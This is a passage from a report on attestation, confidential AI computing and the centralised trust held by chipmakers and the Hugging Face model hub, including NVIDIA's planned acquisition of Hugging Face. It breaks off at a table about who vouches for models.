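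Defenders replied that nobody has to provide an attestation and that owners can turn the chip off. Schoen and Anderson both answered that refusing is a poor option if a bank or an employer insists. GrapheneOS users face this problem because app developers can block the system they chose to install.

In *tcpa rebuttal*, an IBM researcher compared trusted computing to encryption, a neutral tool that governments had wrongly tried to ban because terrorists could use it. The comparison works when a bank checks its own laptops. It is weaker when the bank checks its customers' computers, because encryption lets people keep information from powerful organisations, while attestation helps those organisations demand it.

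Schoen proposed a remedy called "owner override", which would let a physically present owner make the TPM sign a report of their choice. In the example above, someone with an altered loader on their own laptop could report 37 instead of 44. Malware couldn't do this because it can't press a button on the machine, so attestation would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about. An employer could still check its own laptops, since it would be the owner. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* welcomed the idea, but Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that the TCG's members had so far resisted it.

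Schoen acknowledged that owner override would make attestation useless against cheating in online games, because the cheater is often the computer's owner. Preventing cheating has since become a common reason to demand these checks. In 2025, for example, Electronic Arts required PC players of Battlefield 6 to turn on Secure Boot. Owner override would also defeat fraud checks on phones and prevent people who rent a server from using attestation to check on the company that owns it. The Trusted Computing Group reports that cloud customers now expect continuous proof that the machines running their work are genuine. An operator with an override could fake that proof, including for the AI chips it rents out.

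The override would therefore help a phone owner facing a dominant app developer but harm a small company that rents servers from a large one, though a law could treat the two cases differently. Stefan Bechtold, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in 2003, considered banning the misuse of attestation data instead, but couldn't decide between the ban and the override. He recognised that a company could easily disguise an anti-competitive motive as a security concern. A court judging an app's refusal to run on GrapheneOS would face this difficulty, since the developer could cite fraud and GrapheneOS could answer that its system is more secure than many certified phones.

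More than 20 years later, several of the critics' specific fears have proved wrong or premature, but the mechanism they described does exist.

| Concern raised in 2003 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Software companies would lock documents so that rivals' programs couldn't open them (Anderson) | This hasn't become normal. LibreOffice, a free rival to Microsoft Office, opens Word files. |
| By 2008, the cost of turning the technology off might be intolerable (Anderson) | Wrong for PCs, most of which still work with Secure Boot off, though some games don't. |
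| Free software would need a certificate specific to each machine (Anderson) | Wrong in detail. Linux distributors do need Microsoft's signature, but one signed shim works on most PCs. |
| Online payments might become inconvenient without an approved computer (Anderson) | Partly right, but for phone apps and not for websites on PCs. |
| Websites would turn away people with unapproved software (Schoen) | Not in general. Google engineers proposed a form of attestation for browsers in 2023 and dropped it that year after public criticism. |
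| Owners could refuse to attest only at the price of losing services (both) | Right for Android, where some apps reject GrapheneOS. |

Anderson and Schoen were writing about PCs, but their warnings fit phones better. One likely reason is that no single company could impose attestation on the web. A website that rejected every computer without an approved configuration would have lost many customers, and PCs came from many makers, with different software and chips of different ages. On Android, Google already certified the devices, ran the main app store and supplied developers with the software for connecting to its services, so it could add the check to a system most phones already used.

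## How does AI hardware prove what it is running, and who must be believed?

Customers who rent an AI server need to check the company's machine, whereas a bank's app checks the customer's phone. Suppose a developer pays a hosting company to run Kimi K3 on confidential documents. The developer wants evidence that the server is running K3 and that the company's staff can't read the documents.

Ordinary encryption protects documents in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to work on them. Confidential computing protects them during this work by doing it in an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware seals off from the machine's owner. The industry definition in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* also requires attestation, without which the developer couldn't tell a real enclave from an imitation.

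### Checking a rented server

Intel and AMD make processors that can run a confidential virtual machine, which works like a separate computer whose memory the host can't read. The check starts with the processor hashing the virtual machine's software as it loads and signing a report that contains the hash, much as a TPM does.

To verify an AMD report, the developer needs the certificate for a key unique to that chip. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* tells customers to fetch it from AMD and trace it to AMD's root certificate. AMD distributes these certificates from a single worldwide address, according to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. Intel supplies the certificates, revocation lists and firmware version data for its own processors. According to Intel's *Infrastructure setup*, the data for checking a report expires after 30 days, so a verifier can't use a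 stored copy for longer.

K3 does most of its work on GPUs, which need a check of their own. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the steps for NVIDIA's H100 by intercepting messages between the software and the chip:

1. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which signs its reports.
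3. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects five certificates that link this signing key to NVIDIA's root. Some of them come from the GPU's driver, which an attacker might have altered, so the software uses its own copy of the root.
4. The software asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
5. The software requests the GPU's report, which holds 64 measurements, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files. A mismatch fails the check.

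The developer now has evidence about the software and the chips, but none about K3. To fill this gap, Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, builds a tree of hashes over the weights, similar to the Merkle trees in certificate logs, and includes the top hash in what the processor measures. The server checks each block of weights against the tree as it reads that block. If a host substituted a smaller model, either the measurement would change or the read would fail. Because K3's weights are public, anyone with a genuine copy can calculate the correct top hash.

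Few users will do all of this themselves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the program that checks the GPU is part of the measured software, and the model can't start until the check succeeds. Users verify the processor's report and rely on that program to check the GPU.

| Job | Intel processor | AMD processor | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
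| Certifying the chip's key and revoking it | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Supplying reference values for the chip's firmware | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
| Supplying reference values for the virtual machine | Whoever built or approved it | Whoever built or approved it | Not applicable |
| Checking the report | Intel's Trust Authority service or the user's own verifier | The user's own verifier or a hosted service | NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or a local verifier |

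### The vendor as verifier

Separate organisations could do the jobs in the table, but according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA runs online services for the reference values, the revocation checks and the final verdict on its GPUs.

Other verifiers depend on these services. When a server has both an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, Intel (2026) checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no verdict at all. Intel can instead run a local GPU verifier, which still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

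NVIDIA comes close to meeting Nottingham's definition of centralization, since it can observe, control and charge for these checks. The privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its verification service says the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. NVIDIA also controls the reference values, so a GPU with firmware it hasn't listed will fail the check. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists usage-based pricing for both remote and local checking, and it rates the remote service highest for security and lowest for local control. Organisations that can't connect to the internet can keep the data on their own premises, but NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* requires an agreement with the company.

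### What a pass proves

A successful check shows that particular code started on a genuine chip with the chip's protections on. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since K3 would still pass if its weights contained a hidden flaw.

Proof of what software is running doesn't show that the operator is honest. If the hosting company wrote a program that saved every document to its own database, the processor would measure that program accurately, and the developer would receive valid proof of running software that spies on them. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists this kind of logging among the things its technology can't prevent, along with malicious software images, flawed code, a compromised administrator of the decryption keys, and physical attacks. The server's owner can also switch the technology off.

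To rule out spying, someone has to read the measured code. The Trusted Computing Group suggests either publishing the software for anyone to inspect or paying for one audit that all of a vendor's customers can rely on. Sharing one audit saves money, just as 1,000 users save by sharing a verifier, but it also gives the auditor the same power as that verifier.

The chip is harder still to inspect, because NVIDIA publishes few technical details and keeps most of the relevant software closed. Gu and colleagues tried to read roughly 4.2 million locations through which a server's owner can reach an H100's controls. With the protections on, 1,042 still returned data, and no public documentation explains all of them. They also found that commands to the GPU were encrypted but much of the information about them was not, so a hostile owner could follow the activity and perhaps reorder or repeat commands.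 They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

### Apple's public log

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In the 2024 announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish every version of the software the service uses and record each one in an append-only log. Apple's devices send data only to servers that attest to running software on the public list. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for Apple engineers, even during an outage, and requires that attackers be unable to single out a particular user's data.

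With the log, users no longer have to take Apple's word for which software its servers run. If a government ordered Apple to install a version that saved people's requests, Apple would have to publish that version before any phone would send requests to it, and researchers could find it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a log doesn't prove anyone has checked what is in it.

Users still have to trust Apple's hardware keys and the software on their own phones, which determines whether a server passes verification. At first Apple designed the server chips, ran the servers and wrote the phone's software, so it could in principle have faked every step of the verification alone.

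That changed in June 2026, when Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, confirmed that the company's most advanced cloud model would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres (Richmond, 2026, *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*). Sina's *苹果确认采用英伟达GPU 顶级云端AI部署在谷歌云* (2026) reported that the Apple executive Amar Subramanya described the move as an extension of Private Cloud Compute. Apple's users now depend on NVIDIA's keys as well, and Google has physical possession of the machines, so more companies can make a damaging mistake. But the Trusted Computing Group sees an advantage in having different companies make and run the hardware, because an attack may then require them to collude.

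### When a chip's key leaks

Researchers with physical access to machines have recovered attestation keys from confidential computing chips. Once a key is stolen, a valid signature is no longer good evidence, because a verifier can't distinguish the chip from a thief using its key.

Only the chip's maker can repair the damage from a security flaw. AMD's processors derive their signing key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. A firmware fix produces a new key, so AMD must issue a new certificate. Owners of some Intel servers have to register them again after a security fix, and Intel confirms that each server is genuine and not revoked. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the certificate chain in a sample verdict from Intel's documentation expires on the last day of the year 9999, so in practice those certificates last until NVIDIA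 withdraws them.

When browsers stopped trusting the certificate authority DigiNotar, its customers could buy certificates from another one. A company with 1,000 NVIDIA GPUs can't ask AMD to certify them, because NVIDIA put the keys in the chips. If NVIDIA had a security failure, the company would need NVIDIA to provide the fix and the reference values that identify repaired machines, and to revoke compromised ones. A serious security failure can therefore leave customers more dependent on the vendor that caused it.

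The vendor also judges how serious its own failure is. Revoking certificates could make customers' machines unusable for confidential work. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation result can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, which gives a vendor some reason to hesitate to revoke. Customers can be stricter than the vendor, for example by refusing chips with old firmware, but they can't issue a replacement certificate.

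### A decentralized network with two chipmakers

Some projects try to avoid the large cloud companies by renting out strangers' machines. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe Targon, a network where anyone with suitable hardware can contribute a server anonymously. Most of them work for Manifold Labs, which runs Targon, and two work for Intel.

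Each provider receives a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. Targon keeps the key and releases it only if the processor's measurements match the expected values. About every 72 minutes, the server must repeat this proof to one of the network's validators, who check servers and help decide how much each provider earns. The validators don't have access to Intel's verification service, so they pass the evidence to Targon, which sends the processor's part to Intel and then checks NVIDIA's part itself.

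The design requires trust in Intel and NVIDIA, but not in the providers or validators. Its threat model excludes the theft of either company's root keys. Patidar and colleagues acknowledge that decentralization redistributes the trust problem rather than eliminating it.

Targon is an intermediary by choice. Validators could have their own accounts with Intel, and Patidar and colleagues plan to explore ways for users to check servers themselves through Intel's service. Intel and NVIDIA's role would be harder to change, because the network relies on them to vouch for strangers' computers.

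### Locking weights to approved hardware

Attestation can also protect a model from the people who run it. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for builders whose customers insist on running a model on their own machines. Otherwise, the builder has only a contract to rely on once the weights leave its servers. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said, as quoted in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

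The builder encrypts the weights and writes a manifest that identifies them, lists the approved software and states what hardware evidence a server must supply. The builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key, both sign the manifest. To get the key, a server must answer a single-use challenge with reports from its processor and, if the manifest requires it, its GPU. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only the server's enclave can open it. The server must then renew its permission regularly or stop and erase the key.

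The public demonstration tests much less than this. Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article, *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, describes a run with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, in which the software released the key to an approved program and refused an altered one. All 91 published tests passed, but according to Pogorelec they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has run the real exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration can't confirm this. Siddique also warns that approving a program doesn't make it safe. If an approved program has a function for exporting the weights, the customer may still be able to export them.

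A manifest would do nothing for K3 itself, because anyone can download the unencrypted weights and run them on any machine that can hold them, without anyone approving the hardware. Approval can become necessary when a company fine-tunes K3 on its own data and encrypts the result. The company then decides which machines may run its version, but it can choose only machines with chips whose makers provide attestation.

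Customers can have a similar effect. NVIDIA's attestation requires data-centre hardware, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, so a host with consumer graphics cards can't supply it. The host can still offer a smaller open-weight model that fits on its cards, but if customers begin to insist on attestation, it will lose them to hosts with approved chips, even though the model's publisher never restricted who could run it.

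### Proving compliance to a regulator or a rival state

Regulators could use the same signatures. Tina Morrison joined the startup EQTYLab after 17 years in the US government, where she worked as a health regulator. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, she says that companies still submit test reports as hard-to-verify PDFs, some made from screenshots. EQTYLab's software uses enclaves to sign a record of the data, code and machine behind each result. An auditor can check the record without seeing the data. EQTYLab offers these records as evidence of compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Morrison puts the computing overhead at 10%.

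A signed record can show that a company did the work it reported, but not that it did nothing else, because unreported work could run on other machines. A regulator would therefore need to know how many chips the company has and where they are. Attestation doesn't reveal a machine's location. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes identifying GPUs by small differences in memory timing and combining this with network evidence of where they are. The method needs no key from the vendor, but it is better at exposing a false location than at confirming a true one.

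A treaty is harder to verify than a domestic rule, because a state may distrust the chipmaker as well as the company using the chips. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs and to have chips report on each run. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust them not to keep copies of the chips' secrets or certify false keys at Washington's request. American inspectors would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

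The attestation systems described above all assume an honest vendor, so they can't settle this. Adding the other state's signature to each certificate wouldn't help much, since a signature can't reveal a back door in the chip. Inspectors could open a random sample of chips and compare them with the agreed design, but the makers would have to disclose their designs, and a small change might escape notice. The two states could instead build a simple monitoring device together and check each other's work.

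Inspectors could also avoid relying on the chips' signatures by rerunning a random sample of the declared work on machines they control. Unless a mathematical proof could replace the rerun, they would need the model and some of its training data, which a state might guard more closely than its chips.

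## How did an open model hub become a point of control?

Attestation can show that a server is running weights with a particular hash, but someone still has to tell the developer which weights are Kimi K3's. People usually rely on Hugging Face to identify open-weight models. The company hosts the files, labels the accounts that upload them, scans uploads for malware and decides which models visitors see first. No rule gives Hugging Face this role, and anyone may publish a model elsewhere.

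### What Hugging Face checks and what it chooses

Malware scanning, safe file formats and verified accounts each test a claim about a file or its publisher. Gated downloads, removals, search ranking and default loading paths only affect who can get a model and how easily.

| Function | What Hugging Face does | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Searches uploaded files for signs of malicious code | That the scanner found nothing it recognises |
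| Safe file formats | Promotes a format that can't run code when someone opens it | That opening the weights runs no hidden program, which anyone can confirm alone |
| Verified accounts | Marks accounts that it has matched to an organisation | Who controls the account, on Hugging Face's word |
| Gated downloads | Makes users log in and meet the publisher's conditions | Nothing about the model |
| Removals | Takes down uploads that break its rules | Nothing, though a check may prompt a removal |
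| Search ranking | Orders models by measures such as downloads and likes | Nothing |
| Default loading paths | Supplies software that fetches models from its own site unless told otherwise | Nothing |

The claim that a model uses a safe file format comes closest to one developers can check themselves. Many older models use pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Hugging Face's alternative, safetensors, holds only numbers and their labels, but many models don't use it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found model sizes in the hub's safetensors records for only 23.6% of models and estimated the rest from file sizes.

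A safe format also protects only the weights. It wouldn't have helped anyone who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter, because the malware was in a separate script that the page told visitors to run.

A verified account would have helped, at least for visitors who knew to look for the mark. According to Hugging Face (2026), more than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts. Much like a web certificate, the mark ties a name to whoever controls an account. But a website's owner can choose among many certificate authorities, while a publisher on Hugging Face can get the mark only from Hugging Face.

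The publisher of a gated model sets conditions for access, which may include giving a name and email address and waiting for approval, and Hugging Face enforces them. This lets the publisher check who wants the model, but it gives users no new information about the model itself.

Many people also treat search ranking as a check, though it isn't one. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on the trending list, helped by likes from hundreds of machine-made accounts. Download counts can mislead even without fraud. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models, keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

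Which publishers get noticed also depends on the measure used to rank models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises the company's own figures for January to August 2026, in which 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads and none of the 25 most downloaded models was released that year. A visitor who sorts by downloads therefore sees mostly old models. The trending list gives new publishers a better chance, but the impostors manipulated that list.

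Default loading paths attract less attention than rankings but may matter more. A programmer typically writes an account name and a model name in a line of code, and the software downloads the model from Hugging Face. The programmer never decides to trust Hugging Face, because the software comes with it set as the default source, which works like a trust list with one entry.

### How the hub grew

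Hugging Face began in 2016 as a consumer chatbot. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), it changed direction after releasing Transformers, a free library for using AI models, which attracted more users than the chatbot had. In 2019 people began using its site to share versions of two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. The site had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and 18 million users and 3 million models by September 2026.

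The company makes its money from business contracts and paid hosting, and gives away the library and the public hub. It was earning about $70 million a year in 2023. In 2026 the figure was about $150 million, according to The Information, as cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026).

With this business model, Hugging Face has little reason to close off open models. Lee and colleagues argue that it benefits from remaining the place where people find, convert and run them, and that competitors will share that place only if it seems neutral. The list of investors in its 2023 funding round supports this argument. It includes Google and Amazon, which compete in cloud computing, and NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which compete in chips.

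Verification seems to have played only a small part in this growth. People came for a convenient library and free hosting, and the scans and account marks matter as much as they do because the users were already there. That counts against the idea that the need for verification created the hub, and fits better with Nottingham's point that economies of scale also concentrate services. Verification then adds to the hub's existing position, since a mark is worth more on the site where everyone looks.

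### Many publishers, one platform

Longpre and colleagues used weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads between them. The dropped models made up more than half of the hub's models but only 2.4% of downloads.

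The study's measures include the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each developer's share of downloads. If one developer had every download, the index would be 1. If three developers had 50%, 30% and 20%, it would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If 100 developers had equal shares, it would be 0.01.

For trends over time, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because raw counts would have favoured old models that automated software still downloads. They also credited downloads of adapted models to the developer of the original.

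By these measures, concentration among developers fell. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the 100 largest developers had more than 90%. The index dropped steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, as hobbyists and online communities began to publish their own versions. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half.

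But the study counts only downloads from Hugging Face, so it can show how publishers share the hub but not how large the hub is compared with other sites. If Hugging Face handled 90% of all model downloads and one rival handled the rest, the concentration index for hubs would be 0.82, no matter how many developers published on them. The study has no data to check that 90% against. Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face the primary global platform, and few people in the field would disagree.

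Longpre and colleagues attribute 49.6% of downloads to 2,875 models, while Hugging Face's spring 2026 report attributes the same share to the 200 most downloaded models, which it calls 0.01% of the total. The paper's figure counts every model that was among the 200 most downloaded in any of 265 weeks. The four people who wrote the report also worked on the paper, so they probably shortened "the top 200 in each week" to "the top 200". The paper's figure is the safer one. It also describes a less static market, in which an average of about ten models a week reached the top 200 for the first time.

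The decline in concentration may not last. Longpre and colleagues thought that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, might be starting a new consolidation. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, because Lambert and Brand left out image generators and most specialised models, where small publishers are strong.

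Some popular publishers distribute models made by others. Among models created in the study's last year, lmstudio-community had the most downloads, with 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. The lmstudio-community account repackages other developers' models so that they run in LM Studio, a program for using AI on a personal computer. Someone who downloads a repackaged model relies on the repackager not to have changed anything important, and usually knows the repackager only as a name on Hugging Face.

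Researchers depend on the hub as well. Longpre and colleagues used the hub's internal records, which are more precise than the public ones, and their public dashboard gives slightly different results. Lambert and Brand got their figures up to July 2025 from Hugging Face and collected later ones themselves from the public site. Outsiders who want to measure Hugging Face's power must rely largely on data the company supplies.

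### Running models at home

A developer can avoid hosting companies by running a smaller model on a laptop, often with llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. Meta had just released LLaMA, an open-weight model whose official code was written for an expensive NVIDIA chip. Gerganov made LLaMA run on ordinary processors, partly by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 3.5 at 4 bits, which fits in most laptops' memory. LM Studio and Ollama, another popular program for running models at home, both build on llama.cpp.

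Gerganov wanted to reduce people's dependence on cloud companies. To find out who controls the project now, Lee and colleagues collected all 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the files altered, and worked out each author's employer from the project's membership list, email addresses and profiles.

Individual contributors made about 65% of the project's changes in its earliest months and about 30% by 2026, while the share made by companies and the core team grew. Individuals may still be contributing as much as ever, since the project as a whole has grown. Counting changes also treats a corrected typo like a major redesign, and some authors' employers are unknown. But the shift is large, and it happened even though the project still accepts work from anyone.

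In February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, and its core team became Hugging Face employees. The code kept its MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Lee and colleagues think ggml.ai joined mainly for financial reasons. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had invested enough to start the company but not to sustain it permanently, and somebody had to review changes and fix faults every week. The move doesn't explain the fall in individuals' share, because the study kept counting long-standing core developers separately from other Hugging Face staff.

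Hugging Face's engineers had already connected llama.cpp to the hub. llama.cpp reads GGUF files, but most developers publish their models in another format, so the engineers added a script that converts models from the hub's format to GGUF. They also added an option to load a model directly from the hub by name. Users can still convert a file from anywhere and open it from a disk, but using the hub takes fewer steps.

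Lee and colleagues describe the company as approaching an "obligatory passage point", the French sociologist Michel Callon's term for a position that others have to go through to reach their own goals. The hub is not yet obligatory, since llama.cpp runs offline once the user has a model file, and the licence doesn't require anyone to get that file from the hub. But the hub now influences which models people find, which conversion script they use, and where the software looks for models first.

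The laboratories that make the models have allowed the hub to become a point of control. Among 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median laboratory had contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models. The core team made 34.4% of these changes, and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify made 30.2%. A laboratory that publishes only its weights leaves others to decide when, or whether, the model will work on a laptop.

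Chip makers have been more active, since llama.cpp gives them a way to reach customers outside the data centres that NVIDIA dominates. By March 2026, the project supported 17 kinds of hardware. Much of this support works only on one maker's chips, but Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics chips, works across brands. Even an open standard can favour the company that does most of the work on it. NVIDIA's share of the changes to the Vulkan code rose from almost nothing before late 2024 to about half by 2026. One of them added a feature that works only on NVIDIA's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all brands could follow.

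### NVIDIA's offer

In late 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment that would have made NVIDIA its largest minority shareholder. According to Forlini (2026), the founders wanted to keep their independence. Less than a year later, they agreed to sell NVIDIA the whole company. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that "the planets aligned" during the summer and that NVIDIA had come to seem the perfect home.

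Huang (2026) announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on September 3, at a price of $12,930,300,000. The figure is apparently a joke, because 129303 is the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji. The price is also about 86 times the company's annual revenue, so NVIDIA must see some value in Hugging Face beyond its current business.

Fortune (2026) suggested that a healthy supply of open models protects NVIDIA's sales. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are all developing their own chips, but people who download open models usually run them on NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA therefore has an interest in keeping the hub open to every model, but less of an interest in making those models run equally well on other companies' chips. In w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face*, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said that the deal would give NVIDIA "control of the town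 square" and an early view of where AI technology is heading.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which compete with NVIDIA, also invested in the hub's last funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They will profit from the sale but lose whatever influence they had as shareholders.

Huang promised that Hugging Face will remain an open platform and support open models from every developer. He also promised that users will choose their own models, cloud companies and chips, and that nobody will need NVIDIA's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, found three of them in NVIDIA's filing with the US financial regulator: the platform will stay open, people will go on uploading and downloading what they choose, and support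 for other chip makers will continue. The promise not to require NVIDIA's hardware appears only in public statements, not in the filing. The filing is addressed to investors and isn't a contract with the hub's users.

Huang's promises deal with exclusion, but a hub can favour a company without excluding anyone. They don't cover how the site ranks models, which hardware it suggests first, or how it decides on removals. They also don't limit what NVIDIA may learn from download records, which could reveal that a customer is trying models tuned for AMD's chips. Huang gave no end date for the promises and named no outside body to check whether NVIDIA keeps them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports a slightly broader promise, that the platform would not put NVIDIA's hardware ahead of rival chips. That would cover suggestions as well as requirements,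 but someone would need to be able to check it.

Huang's announcement doesn't mention llama.cpp either. If the deal goes through, NVIDIA will employ the people who review the code that lets open models run on AMD, Apple, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm chips. They could continue as before. But a company that wanted to favour its own products could review some changes more slowly than others without rejecting any, and outsiders would find that hard to prove.

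NVIDIA already certifies its own GPUs and checks their attestation reports. The purchase would also give it the site where developers see which account belongs to Moonshot. A developer who rents an NVIDIA server to run K3 could then depend on NVIDIA to identify both the chip and the model.

On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials also wanted to know whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. Reuters cited two unnamed people. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but didn't report the questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The department declined to comment.

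The inquiry runs alongside a longer investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it pressured buyers of its chips. The inquiry doesn't commit the department to act, and the department had not announced a decision by early December.

Huang, who had made the promises NVIDIA was supposed to keep, resigned as chief executive on November 11. The board reinstated him on November 23, and he resumed the job on December 1. Delangue said these changes had not derailed the sale, and on December 4 NVIDIA still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval.

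### What leaving would cost

Hugging Face's position would be much weaker if everyone could easily leave, and in several ways they can. Many popular models carry licences that allow anyone to copy and republish them. A blog post by MoClaw, a software company, put the share at 71.5% of the top 1,000 models on the hub, though this is only a rough guide. If Hugging Face deleted one of these models, anyone with a copy could legally post it somewhere else.

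Plenty of copies would keep working whatever happened to the hub. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once, keep it on its own machines and never return, and that cloud services store models in the same way. Nobody could recall these copies, unlike web certificates and attestation keys, which an authority can revoke while they are in use.

Other sites also distribute models. Lambert and Brand say that ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba, may carry meaningful traffic, though they have no figures for it. Ollama has its own collection. Mirrors copy files from Hugging Face and serve them from another address, and users can point Hugging Face's own download software at one. Lambert and Brand found that usage data from other sources follow much the same pattern as Hugging Face's downloads. This suggests that the same models are popular everywhere, but it doesn't show how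 many people already get them outside Hugging Face.

Each alternative has its own gatekeeper or depends on Hugging Face. ModelScope belongs to a company whose Qwen models compete with most of the others on the site. Ollama chooses what goes into its collection. A mirror can protect users from an outage or a blocked connection, but it gets new models from Hugging Face.

A developer who only downloads models loses very little by leaving the hub. If Moonshot also put K3 on ModelScope, the developer could download it there and use hashes from one site to check files from the other. K3's 2.8 terabytes would take about six hours to download from either site at one gigabit per second.

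An established laboratory could afford to host its own models. If Moonshot hosted K3 itself and paid one cent for each gigabyte it sent out, each complete download would cost $28, and 10,000 downloads would cost $280,000. People would look for the model wherever it was, but the laboratory would lose some visibility and the links from other people's work. Alibaba's Qwen family, for example, has more than 113,000 derivative models on Hugging Face, each of which can lead a visitor back to the original.

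A small publisher couldn't leave so easily. Someone who adapts a model for a minority language and posts it on Hugging Face gets free hosting, a place in the search results, and software that can load the model by name. On a personal website, the same files might attract almost no users, and any users would have less reason to trust them. Hugging Face is already a gatekeeper for such publishers. None of the studies measures how much of its audience a publisher keeps after a removal.

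Tools are the hardest part to move. The licence for llama.cpp lets anyone copy it and change the site it downloads models from. They would then have to maintain support for 17 kinds of hardware and more than 100 families of models without the team that does it now. Users of the original would keep the old default unless they heard about the copy and switched.

Hugging Face still has less power over model publishers than Google has over certificate authorities. A website has to work in every major browser, so a CA's business can be ruined if one browser refuses its certificates. A model publisher can easily upload the same files to several hubs without losing anything on Hugging Face. If NVIDIA openly broke its promises, large laboratories and chip makers would have good reason to move their models to another hub, and many users would follow. A gradual change in rankings or defaults would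 give them less reason to move, and they might not notice it.

Model files would be easy to move off Hugging Face, because developers can check a copy from any source by comparing hashes. It is harder to move the evidence that the moonshotai account belongs to Moonshot, because that depends on a label only Hugging Face can give.

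## Who vouches for models, test scores and AI agents?

Moonshot could make this evidence independent of Hugging Face by signing K3, because a signature stays with the files on any hub. But someone would still have to vouch for the signer. Users face the same problem with claims about how good a model is, whether it counts as open source, which AI agent is visiting a website, and where a photograph came from.

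| Claim | Who keeps the list | How to get on it | Cost of being left off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: this publisher signed these files | Sigstore, which decides whose logins it accepts | Log in through an accepted provider | Small so far, because few users check signatures |
| Quality: this model is better than that one | Arena, a company that ranks models by public votes | Submit a model and collect votes | Less attention and less feedback from users |
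| Openness: this model is open source | The Open Source Initiative for the label, the European Commission for the legal exemption | Publish enough of the model under a suitable licence | More paperwork in the EU |
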